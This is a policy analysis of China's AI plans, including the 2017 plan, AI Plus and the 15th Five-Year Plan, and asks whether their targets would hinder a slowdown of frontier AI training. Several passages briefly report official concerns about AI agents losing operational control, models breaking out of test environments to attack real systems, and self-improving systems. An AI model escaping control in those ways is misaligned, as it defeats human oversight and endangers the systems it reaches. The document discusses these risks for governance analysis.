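# China's AI industrial policy as an obstacle to restraint on advanced AI

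## What counts as a commitment, as restraint and as lock-in?

China's government has treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan). The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two later documents build on it. In August 2025 the State Council set out AI Plus (also written AI+), an initiative to spread AI through six areas of the economy and society. In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and includes chapters on computing power, AI models and the wider use of AI.

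In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Chinese officials and state media rejected the idea. Their reaction doesn't show whether China's leaders could slow development if they later wanted to, or whether a decade of plans, targets and spending would hinder them. The answer depends on what the plans oblige anyone to do, what kind of slowdown is at issue, and what China would look like without the plans.

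### From Party signal to provincial plan

Policy usually begins with a signal from the top of the Communist Party: a study session of the Politburo (the Party's leading body), a plenum of its Central Committee, or the leadership's economic conference each December. For example, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) notes that a plenum in July 2024 called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety, and that the leadership promoted AI Plus at that year's economic conference. Officials and outside observers study the wording of these signals to predict what will follow. The newsletter AI Safety in China interpreted one official summary on AI risk as a possible sign of faster work on standards or regulations.

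The five-year plan gathers many signals into a single text. Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, describes it as an apex plan, with every ministry, agency, province and municipality writing its own five-year plan beneath it. The national plan's table of main indicators contains binding targets, which officials must meet, and expected targets, which only state what the government hopes for. On paper, the plan ties leaders to fewer hard numbers than it once did. The People's Daily article *20项主要指标，描绘未来五年中国发展新图景* (2026) counts 20 indicators in the new table, 12 expected and 8 binding. Hofman counts 21, because one indicator has two parts, and notes that the 13th plan, a decade earlier, had 33, almost 60 percent of them binding. Even economic growth no longer has a five-year number. The plan calls for growth to stay "within a reasonable range", and the leadership picks a figure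 each year.

Below the five-year plan are the State Council's own documents. Some are called plans, like the one from 2017. Others are called "opinions", a milder word for guidance that lower levels of government still have to act on. One of these is the AI Plus document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which is addressed to all provincial governments and every ministry and sets them goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Provinces respond with their own targets. Singer and Sheehan report that Liaoning, in the north-east, set a goal of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

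In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the 2017 AI plan to a list of wishes for Santa, with little on how to fulfil them beyond spending money. He thought drafters had included some phrases only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. But he warned against dismissing the plan, because officials spend political capital on such plans and then put considerable resources behind them. Officials can easily reinterpret a vague goal, but the money and careers that become attached to it are harder to redirect.

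Sheehan notes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the State Council issued the major development plans, whereas ministries and agencies one level down wrote almost all the AI regulations. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts these rules into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The Party holds the real power, through committees and commissions within and above these government bodies. A regulator can therefore attach conditions to AI models under the existing plans, but setting aside a State Council goal would almost certainly take a decision by the Party leadership.

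Here, a commitment is any goal, duty or spending that the leadership has announced or paid for and could not drop without someone noticing. A binding target is a strong commitment, while a sentence about "leading" in a government opinion is a weak one, though it may grow stronger as provinces build budgets around it.

### Who does what

Five bodies do most of the work on AI policy. The table follows Sheehan's account of their roles. Its last column follows *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The newsletter sorts the bureaucracy by whether each body mainly wants political control over AI or rapid adoption of it.

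| Body | Part in AI policy | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy across ministries, leads AI Plus, oversees the national computing network | Speed |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry, co-signs AI regulations, runs institutes that set standards and test products | Speed |
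| Ministry of Science and Technology | Led the 2017 AI plan; since 2023 advises the leadership as the office of a Party commission on science | Some attention to frontier risk, less power |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules, registers models and has them tested before release | Control |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles civilian intelligence and political security, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities | Control |

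SCSP calls the mapping imperfect. MIIT co-issued the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises TC260, the standards committee that produced China's main framework on AI risk. Sheehan says that outsiders can see little of the turf wars and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

Influence over AI policy has shifted between agencies. The science ministry led in 2017, and the CAC dominated between 2020 and 2022. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy, though it never announced this. When regulators issued their rules on generative AI in July 2023, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures is one measure of bureaucratic rank. The NDRC, which has the most to gain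 from the spread of AI, also reportedly houses the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute.

The Ministry of State Security is the most recent of the five to speak publicly on this subject. Greitens (2025) describes the ministry as increasingly visible and apparently more influential under Xi Jinping, with counterintelligence and surveillance at the core of its work. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay that listed six categories of AI risk. The first was political security, including the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. According to SCSP, his remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, and they did not include slower development.

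### The two meanings of *anquan*

Much of the confusion about Chinese AI safety comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety, as in protection against accidents, and security, as in protection against enemies. The Chinese government's outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*) lists coordinating development and *anquan* among its guiding principles, and there the word covers food, energy and national defence. The chapter on AI governance calls for *anquan* assessments of AI, which could be translated equally well as safety tests or security reviews.

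The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that for years, when senior Chinese leaders spoke of making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context pointed to national security and sovereign control more than to the technical safety of the systems. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western meanings of "AI safety" have since converged.

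Still, the word's meaning has broadened. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of human control and the abuse of open-source models in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 helped to write. An update in September 2026 addressed the risk of self-improving systems. That same month, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Neither reading can be assumed, so the practical test is whether, under a given measure, officials are checking a model for banned political content or for dangerous abilities.

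### Four grades of restraint

Restraint here means a government decision to slow, set conditions on or stop the training or release of the most capable models for safety reasons. These are degrees of restraint, and China's position differs on each.

In the mildest grade, a government restricts what people may do with a model but not the model itself. China has done this for years, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes in 2023, though mostly to protect the Party's control of information. A May 2026 policy from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT is closer to safety in the narrow sense. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and the policy reserves final decisions for users.

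The next category is conditions on release, under which a developer may train any model but must satisfy the state before releasing it to the public. China already requires companies to register AI models and obtain approval before launch, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays New York Times reporting. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. But the law does not require testing whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Restraint is missing from what the state tests for, though this may be changing. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have begun building a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, and drafting a mandatory standard for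 the safety of AI agents.

A capability threshold for training would apply earlier, while a model is still being developed. A developer would have to pause, or prove its safeguards, once a model showed a specified dangerous ability or a training run passed a specified size. China has partial precedents for this, but no binding rule that would make a company stop training. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. The TC260 framework describes extreme risks, and its categories now guide the drafting of technical standards. SCSP observes that Chinese developers worry far more about breaking content rules than about crossing a future capability threshold.

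The strongest form of restraint is a halt to frontier training, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Neither China nor the United States has accepted one. When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed, according to the American account, to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

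An emergency shutdown falls outside the four grades because it comes after a failure. The grades are about giving something up beforehand, which means accepting a certain loss to avoid a danger that is still only forecast. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes an imagined official response to a rogue AI, which is to cut the power, black out the internet and detain those responsible. The Chinese state could probably do all of that, and the belief that it could is one reason some in China find warnings from Silicon Valley remote.

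How much China would lose by halting depends partly on how its models compare with others. The 2026 evidence suggests that they are near the frontier but behind the best American systems. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working around a shortage of computing power, and Chen Yixin's warning about foreign AI singled out Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure. Neither gives a figure for the gap. If China halted alone, it would give up trying to catch up, but a halt that bound every country would freeze the American lead. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* shows Chinese state media reading the American proposals as having the second effect.

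### Lock-in, and how to tell it from preference

Lock-in is how much harder or more damaging a commitment makes it for China to adopt restraint. The comparison is with an imaginary China with the same ruling Party, rivalry with the United States and technology companies, but without the 2017 AI plan, AI Plus, the AI chapters in its five-year plan or the spending that followed from them.

A China without this industrial policy would still not be cautious about AI. In the 2017 analysis by Creemers and colleagues, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private companies to put China among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030 whatever the government planned. The armed forces would want AI too. Most of Beijing's current resistance to a halt might well exist without the policy, and only the resistance that the policy adds counts as lock-in.

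The same comparison distinguishes a constraint from a preference. Leaders who refuse to slow down because they want to win are not locked in. The plans have become a constraint if leaders who were convinced that the next generation of models was too dangerous to train would run into unmet targets, idle data centres, indebted cities and officials with reasons to delay when they tried to change course. If they could change course with a speech and a new document, the plans only recorded a preference.

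Recent history gives some support to the first possibility. The 2017 goals stood throughout the period that Singer and Sheehan study, while policy tightened in 2020 and loosened again after ChatGPT's release. They attribute these swings to leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of economic growth. If they are right, the plan did not determine how tightly Beijing controlled the industry. But none of the swings stopped the training of models, so the precedent is stronger for limits on use and conditions on release than for a halt.

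The commitments could bind in several ways. Targets may bind directly, if restraint would make a published number unreachable. Officials' careers may also depend on continued expansion, since the plan's indicators feed into the yearly evaluations used to decide promotions, and a mayor may keep pushing AI after Beijing has lost enthusiasm for it. Money already spent cannot be recovered with or without restraint, but the debts and half-empty buildings it leaves behind give some people a reason to lobby for more expansion. Dependence on growth would matter if AI came to account for so much investment and output that slowing it threatened jobs and revenue across the economy.

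The last channel, official doctrine, is the hardest to measure. The five-year plan treats development and *anquan* as aims that support each other. A common phrase in Party circles makes the stronger claim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. An official who holds that view will see a slowdown as dangerous in itself, and would have to be persuaded that the models were more dangerous before accepting one.

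## What do China's AI plans promise, and by when?

China's dated goals for AI begin with the 2017 AI plan. The State Council wrote it to give China a "first-mover advantage", but admitted that the country still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Each of the plan's three stages sets goals for technology and rules, and numerical targets for industry output. The table follows DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo and two other specialists.

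| By | Standing in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
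| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

The core industry would have to grow by a little over 20 percent a year to meet these targets. But the drafters did not define the core industry, say which industries count as related, or specify whether an industry's "scale" means its sales or its value added.

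The drafters gave no measure for becoming the world's primary innovation centre. They listed fields in which they expected breakthroughs by 2030, among them brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. The list does not include large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. China still aims to lead, but its idea of what it would lead in has changed since the drafters wrote, which suggests that a later leadership could redefine the goal again.

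### Safety in the 2017 plan

The State Council's plan describes AI as a disruptive technology that could upset employment, privacy, law and international relations, and says its development should stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". The section on supervision calls for oversight from the design of an algorithm to the use of the finished product, and for developers to be held responsible for their designs. It also says evaluators should look at a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why it behaves as it does). Elsewhere the plan calls for emergency solutions for complex AI situations and for international work on "robot alienation", apparently meaning machines that turn against human purposes.

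A regulator could cite the 2017 plan to justify examining a model before release, or even during development. But the plan's supervision section sets no threshold of dangerous ability or risk at which a developer would have to stop. The section's priorities are the effect on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

The plan's final chapter requires officials to carry the blueprint "to the end", and the science ministry was to house an office for that purpose. But the chapter also provides for yearly and mid-term evaluations, and for adjusting the plan as technology and results change. Nobody seems to have published such an evaluation. OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, a database entry last updated in April 2023, records the plan as not evaluated. Outsiders have little evidence of how, or whether, Beijing revises the plan.

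### AI Plus counts users instead of yuan

In August 2025 the State Council set new numerical targets, mainly for adoption, and gave no output figure for the AI industry. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. The goal for 2035, which has no number, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society, in support of the Party's aim of basically achieving modernization by that year.

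The document does not specify what the 70 percent is a share of, which could be firms, households or devices in use. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables, so ordinary replacement of old phones might raise the figure substantially. Officials will have much freedom to decide when they have met the target.

The six areas are:

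- science and technology, including large models for research and faster discovery
- industry, which here takes in farming and services as well as factories
- consumption, from AI assistants to new kinds of devices
- people's livelihoods, meaning work, education, health and care
- governance, including city management, policing, disaster response and environmental monitoring
- global cooperation, with open-source technology, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations

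Eight further points cover what the initiative needs: models, data, compute, a better environment for applications, open-source software, talent, law and security. The point on models includes a call for a system to assess their capabilities, but the system's stated purpose is to help developers improve the models.

Point 13 calls for more public funding, long-term capital and government purchasing, along with better risk management for state investment in AI. It also calls for revised laws, regulations and ethics codes, progress on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and an "optimized" system of security assessments and model registration. "Optimized" could mean stricter or quicker, and companies and regulators will probably read it differently. Point 13 sets no deadline for legislation and does not commit the government to a single comprehensive AI law.

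Point 14, on security, lists opaque models, hallucinations (confident but false statements) and algorithmic bias as risks, but not loss of human control, which TC260's framework addresses. Point 14 also calls for risk warning and emergency response, and for an "inclusive and prudent" approach that sorts AI into categories and grades. Graded management could give regulators a basis for tougher rules on the most capable models, but the document does not define the grades.

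The closing section puts the Party in charge throughout and makes the NDRC responsible for coordination. Every region and department must adapt the initiative to its own conditions and achieve "tangible results", and propaganda is meant to build a social consensus behind it. The section sets no penalty for missing the adoption goals and assigns no role to the CAC by name.

### The five-year plan: many mentions, no binding AI target

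AI is far more prominent in the 15th Five-Year Plan than the plan's targets suggest. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* counts more than 50 mentions of AI in the draft sent to legislators. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that researchers noticed a new confidence in the text. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

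The plan's main AI passages are in three chapters, available in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The chapter on computing power, algorithms and data calls for more high-performance compute, feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and more efficient ways to train models. It also calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", which is the closest the plan comes to a commitment to build much more capable systems. The next chapter adopts AI Plus and adds the aim of gaining a strategic advantage in industrial applications.

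The third chapter, on rules, promises stronger systems for registering algorithms, making them transparent and assessing their security, and a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Read literally, "full-lifecycle" includes a model's training, which would give regulators a better textual basis for intervening before release than anything in AI Plus, if the leadership wanted them to use it. A separate list of frontier research includes interpretability and AI data governance and security, alongside high-performance chips.

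None of this is binding. Of the plan's 20 main indicators, the eight binding ones cover:

- average years of schooling
- carbon emissions per unit of GDP
- the share of non-fossil energy
- fine-particle air pollution
- surface water quality
- forest cover
- grain production capacity
- energy production capacity

The indicator closest to AI is the share of GDP that comes from the core industries of the digital economy, which is meant to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. This target is expected rather than binding, as is the target for research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year. The binding targets on carbon and clean energy could count against data centres that use a lot of power.

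Under the plan's last chapter, the government must divide up and assign responsibility for binding indicators. For expected indicators in fields such as industrial development, it only has to create favourable policies and a suitable legal environment. The chapter still calls for detailed, assessable measures from every region and department, and gives the plan's priorities preference for central government money. An AI goal can therefore attract funds and attention without being a legal obligation.

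Press coverage has made the commitment sound firmer than it is. MIT FutureTech's article links the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to the bid for leadership in AI and other frontier technologies. In EUCLERA's translation, the plan promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Chips and software matter a great deal to AI, but this part of the plan is about dependence on foreign suppliers and does not mention frontier models.

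### What the new planning law adds

The legislature adopted a National Development Planning Law on 12 March 2026, the same day it approved the five-year plan. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) presents the law as formalizing a system that had long guided the economy, and Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026) describes it as legal backing for the country's main policy blueprints. Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) sets three drafts beside the final text, and all four begin by stating that the law is meant to regulate the drafting of national plans and guarantee that officials carry them out. Tong Weidong, a legal official at the legislature, told the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that the law would ensure the plans' "continuity, stability, and authority" and give investors stable expectations.

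This looks like a step towards lock-in, since promising investors stability makes it harder for a government to change course. The effect on AI is probably small. The five-year plan cites the law in the same chapter that distinguishes binding targets from expected ones, so expected targets have not become legal duties. Changing the plan's text still takes several steps. If an evaluation shows that the plan needs adjusting, the State Council drafts a proposal, the Party's Central Committee approves it, and the legislature's Standing Committee then examines it. The mid-term evaluation, which should fall around 2028, would be a natural time to make changes.

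A limit on training might not need that procedure, because it would not contradict any number in the plan and its supporters could present it as part of the promised risk management system. Opponents would point to the passages on general AI and on improving models. Neither side could win on the wording alone, so the Party leadership would have to decide.

The yearly Government Work Report, which the premier delivers to the legislature, adds instructions for 2026. According to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026), the government will expand AI Plus, speed up the use of smart devices and agents, and encourage large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors. China Daily's *Highlights of 2026 Government Work Report* (2026) lists the year's main targets, including growth of 4.5 to 5 percent, more than 12 million new urban jobs, about 700 million tonnes of grain and a cut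 of around 3.8 percent in carbon intensity. It lists no numerical target for AI either. A slowdown in AI could cause China to miss one of these targets only indirectly, by reducing growth or employment.

### Plans for manufacturing, energy and software

Plans for single sectors give more detailed numbers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated two of them. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* describes the manufacturing plan as unusually specific for a national AI policy. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) covers a plan that the NDRC and the National Energy Administration sent to provincial authorities and state-owned companies. The industry ministry released the most recent plan, for software, on 20 October 2026, a day after a State Council meeting called for wider use of AI, according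 to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

| Sector | Deadline | Numerical goals |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 typical applications; 1,000 benchmark companies |
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialized large models in deep use; at least 10 demonstration projects; 100 typical applications; 100 technical standards |
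| Software | 2028 | AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies; 100 flagship agents |

Most of these goals are counts of things that officials themselves select or certify, such as 1,000 benchmark companies. These targets are therefore hard to miss, and they set few requirements for how capable the underlying models must be.

A few goals in the same plans are more demanding. The manufacturing plan calls for a secure supply of core AI technologies and an AI industry among the largest in the world by 2027. It also aims for two or three companies with enough global influence to dominate their part of the market. The energy plan calls for China's specialized AI for energy to be generally world-leading by 2030. As in 2017, the plans give no measure for these comparisons.

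Safety is a small part of the sector plans. The manufacturing plan calls for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and for better safety governance, while the energy plan focuses mostly on keeping power supplies secure. ChinaTechNews mentions compliance audits for participating software vendors in late 2026 but does not explain what the auditors will check. The sector plans have the authority of the bodies that issued them. The manufacturing and energy texts are "opinions", like AI Plus, and their numbers do not have the status of the five-year plan's binding targets.

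The software plan came out about a month after American AI executives called for slower development. Ministries spend months preparing such documents, so the plan was probably not a response to the executives. But the debate did not stop Beijing from adding new targets.

### One 2030 target already met, on paper

China's industry ministry has put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), with over 6,600 companies. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported these figures from a ministry press conference on AI Plus. The 2017 plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. By the ministry's count, China has passed that target about four years early, and the industry is three times the size planned for 2025.

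The claim that China has beaten its 2030 goal is plausible, but the lead is so large that the reported figure and the goal may well use different definitions of the core industry. On the path set by the 2017 plan, the industry would have reached roughly 480 billion yuan in 2026, and the reported figure is two and a half times that. The boom that followed ChatGPT may account for much of the difference. But neither the reported figures nor the 2017 targets came with a definition of the core industry. The total depends on whether statisticians count all the sales of a company that makes AI phones or robots, or only the part that comes from AI. Similar labels add to the confusion, since AI Plus refers to core industries of the "intelligent economy" and the five-year plan to core industries of the digital economy.

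Whether the target locks China's leaders into AI growth depends less on the figure's accuracy than on how they use it politically. If the ministry counts the target as met, they can too. By the ministry's count, the industry could shrink by about a sixth and remain above 1 trillion yuan, so a pause in frontier training would reduce future growth but would not by itself make them miss the target.

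Progress toward the other 2030 goals is less clear. 24 Chasa gives no total for related industries, which the 2017 plan expected to exceed 10 trillion yuan. On adoption, it reports that more than 30 percent of large industrial companies now use AI and that shipments of smart devices passed 100 million in the first half of 2026. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 70 percent goal for 2027, because the first covers only large industrial companies and the second counts shipments over six months.

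The remaining goal, to lead the world, can't be met by reaching an output figure. A halt by China alone would make the goal harder to achieve. But Chinese leaders have set no test for it and will decide for themselves whether it has been met. They could declare success by pointing to China's factories, its open-source models or the number of people using AI, even if the most capable model were American. The goal would therefore obstruct restraint only as long as the leadership took "world-leading" to mean having the best models.

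## Do the plans need more powerful models, or wider use of existing ones?

Most of the targets with deadlines in China's AI plans measure how widely people and companies use AI, and none sets a level of ability that Chinese models must reach. If the plans require nothing more, the leadership could limit frontier training and still keep most of its promises, because existing models could keep spreading through factories, offices and phones. This argument fails if wider use depends on better models, or if Beijing has also committed to building the most capable ones.

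### The case that Beijing has committed itself to adoption

Several analysts think Beijing puts adoption ahead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) cites the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, where the official message was to keep AI "application-oriented". It also cites reporting that most delegates at the 2024 session of the legislature saw AGI as a distant goal, though some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) also contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

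The wording of AI Plus fits this view. Matt Sheehan notes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the State Council did not cite AGI as the source of the changes it expects and paid fairly little attention to frontier development. He takes seriously the suspicion that the talk of applications hides an AGI programme, and says nobody can rule it out. But he expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to direct scarce money, chips and talent, and it directs them towards applications.

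The five-year plan continues in the same direction. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) says the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one focuses on putting it to productive use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* makes the same point. A Caixin Global commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Johanna Costigan adds that the premier's 2026 work report did not mention AGI.

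All of this evidence comes from public documents, and a government with a secret frontier programme might publish the same ones. But public plans matter more than secret ones for lock-in, because leaders who paused a secret programme would not have to explain breaking a public promise.

### Will AI Plus work?

Whether a training limit would hurt AI Plus depends partly on what is holding AI Plus back. Sheehan describes such policies as "call and response". The leadership names a technology as a priority, and officials respond with projects because they expect better evaluations and faster promotion. Private investors then follow the subsidies. After the 2017 AI plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a fund for AI companies. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful, but that the 2017 plan, like the 2015 "Internet Plus" campaign, sped up its industry.

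In his pessimistic case, the response will be weaker this time. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, and he cites a Rhodium Group chart showing government revenue falling from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and investors remember the unpredictable regulation of 2018 to 2023. AI is also harder to adopt. A restaurant could easily join a delivery app in the Internet Plus years, but a company that wants AI deep inside its operations needs skilled engineers or a specialized supplier.

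In the optimistic case, richer places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong still have money and can work out the problems before the rest of the country follows. Investors who were waiting for a clear signal now have one. China's factories and hardware companies make it an unusually good place to test robots and industrial AI. The policy also gives officials political cover to experiment and may encourage courts to let developers train on copyrighted work. Sheehan leans towards the pessimistic case. If China does spread AI successfully over the next five to ten years, he expects the credit to go to an economic recovery, technical advances that make AI cheaper and easier to integrate, or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs.

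In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Scott Singer (2025) predicts that China will miss its 2030 goal. Mobile payments already worked when companies set out to spread them, so the companies mostly needed money to find customers. But adapting AI to a hospital's medical procedures, regulations and existing software takes months or years of development. Singer expects most AI Plus projects to stall without investors willing to wait that long. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025 from a year earlier, and he doubts that indebted local governments can fill the gap.

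Both men wrote in September 2025, and financing has become easier to get since then. In DigiChina's collection, Paul Triolo reports that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 percent, and that several makers of AI chips and models had listed on the stock exchange. The industry ministry reports that more than 30 percent of large industrial companies use AI, which also suggests progress but doesn't show how deeply they use it. Sheehan quotes an earlier description of adoption by state companies and local governments as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

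Most of the obstacles in these accounts, such as cities' debts and investors' lost trust, would remain even if Chinese laboratories had a better model. A pause in frontier training would therefore leave the main problems of AI Plus largely unchanged. Reliability is the exception, since a more dependable model would need less adapting to each workplace. If AI Plus disappoints, some officials may look to stronger models to improve its results.

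### Where wider use depends on better models

The State Council's AI Plus plan covers capability as well as adoption. Point 7 supports new model architectures, more efficient training and better handling of complex tasks. *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, concludes that AI Plus stops short of pursuing AGI but has ambitions well beyond immediate applications.

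Agents are the clearest reason to want stronger models, because the adoption target includes them and they need to get many steps right in a row. An agent that has a 99 percent chance of completing each step correctly and can't recover from errors will finish a 50-step job only about 60 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish about 95 percent of the time. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make an unreliable agent good enough for a company to pay for. Chinese companies could also make agents more reliable with the models they have, by giving them shorter tasks, adding automatic checks or having a person approve important steps.

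Use of existing models can also feed back into training. The Chinese government wants valuable applications to drive the "iteration" of models as well as their spread. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025 the laboratory described a system that records how agents use tools in the real world and trains models directly on those records. It presented the work in terms of AI Plus adoption targets. A regulator who wanted to limit training while encouraging use would have to separate two activities that this system combines.

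It is just as hard to tell whether data centres are for training more powerful models or running existing ones. CSET's translator notes that the State Council's term "intelligent compute" usually covers computing power for both. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) gives the official total as 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, without separating the two. If training paused, operators could use many of the same chips to serve users, which might even speed up adoption because China is short of compute. The very large clusters that AI Plus also promotes would lose more of their purpose, because their main advantage is in training a single large model.

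The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument against the adoption-first view. It argues that frontier research and diffusion are inseparable parts of one strategy, because deployment brings growth and political legitimacy while breakthroughs bring independence from foreign technology. Its best evidence comes from local governments. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 to explore "new paths" towards general AI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025.

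Jamestown is less convincing on the national targets. It describes AI Plus as tying AGI to the milestones of 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the numerical targets for those dates are for devices and agents, including phones. The Chinese term it translates as AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. Some of the local events it lists were competitions for applying the technology, which fits either translation. The national goal of leading the world by 2030 supports Jamestown's case better, if China's leaders measure that lead by the strength of the country's models.

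### Have the goals moved in 2026?

The five-year plan's line about exploring paths to general AI is the main sign of a shift toward more powerful AI. AI Safety in China calls it the first appearance of the term in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. Costigan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI". Qian replies that the same passage names general-purpose large models separately, so the drafters probably meant something else by general AI. Her reading fits the text better, but the line sets no deadline, budget or test of success. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in the idea but not convinced that everything depends on it.

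Qian finds that many Chinese scientists describe a kind of general AI that puts more weight than the American version on robots and on "world models", systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action. One of these scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. A limit on training very large language models would not restrict much of this work. Chinese government officials said in 2026 that the industry ministry would encourage research on world models and brain-inspired AI, alongside chips and basic algorithms.

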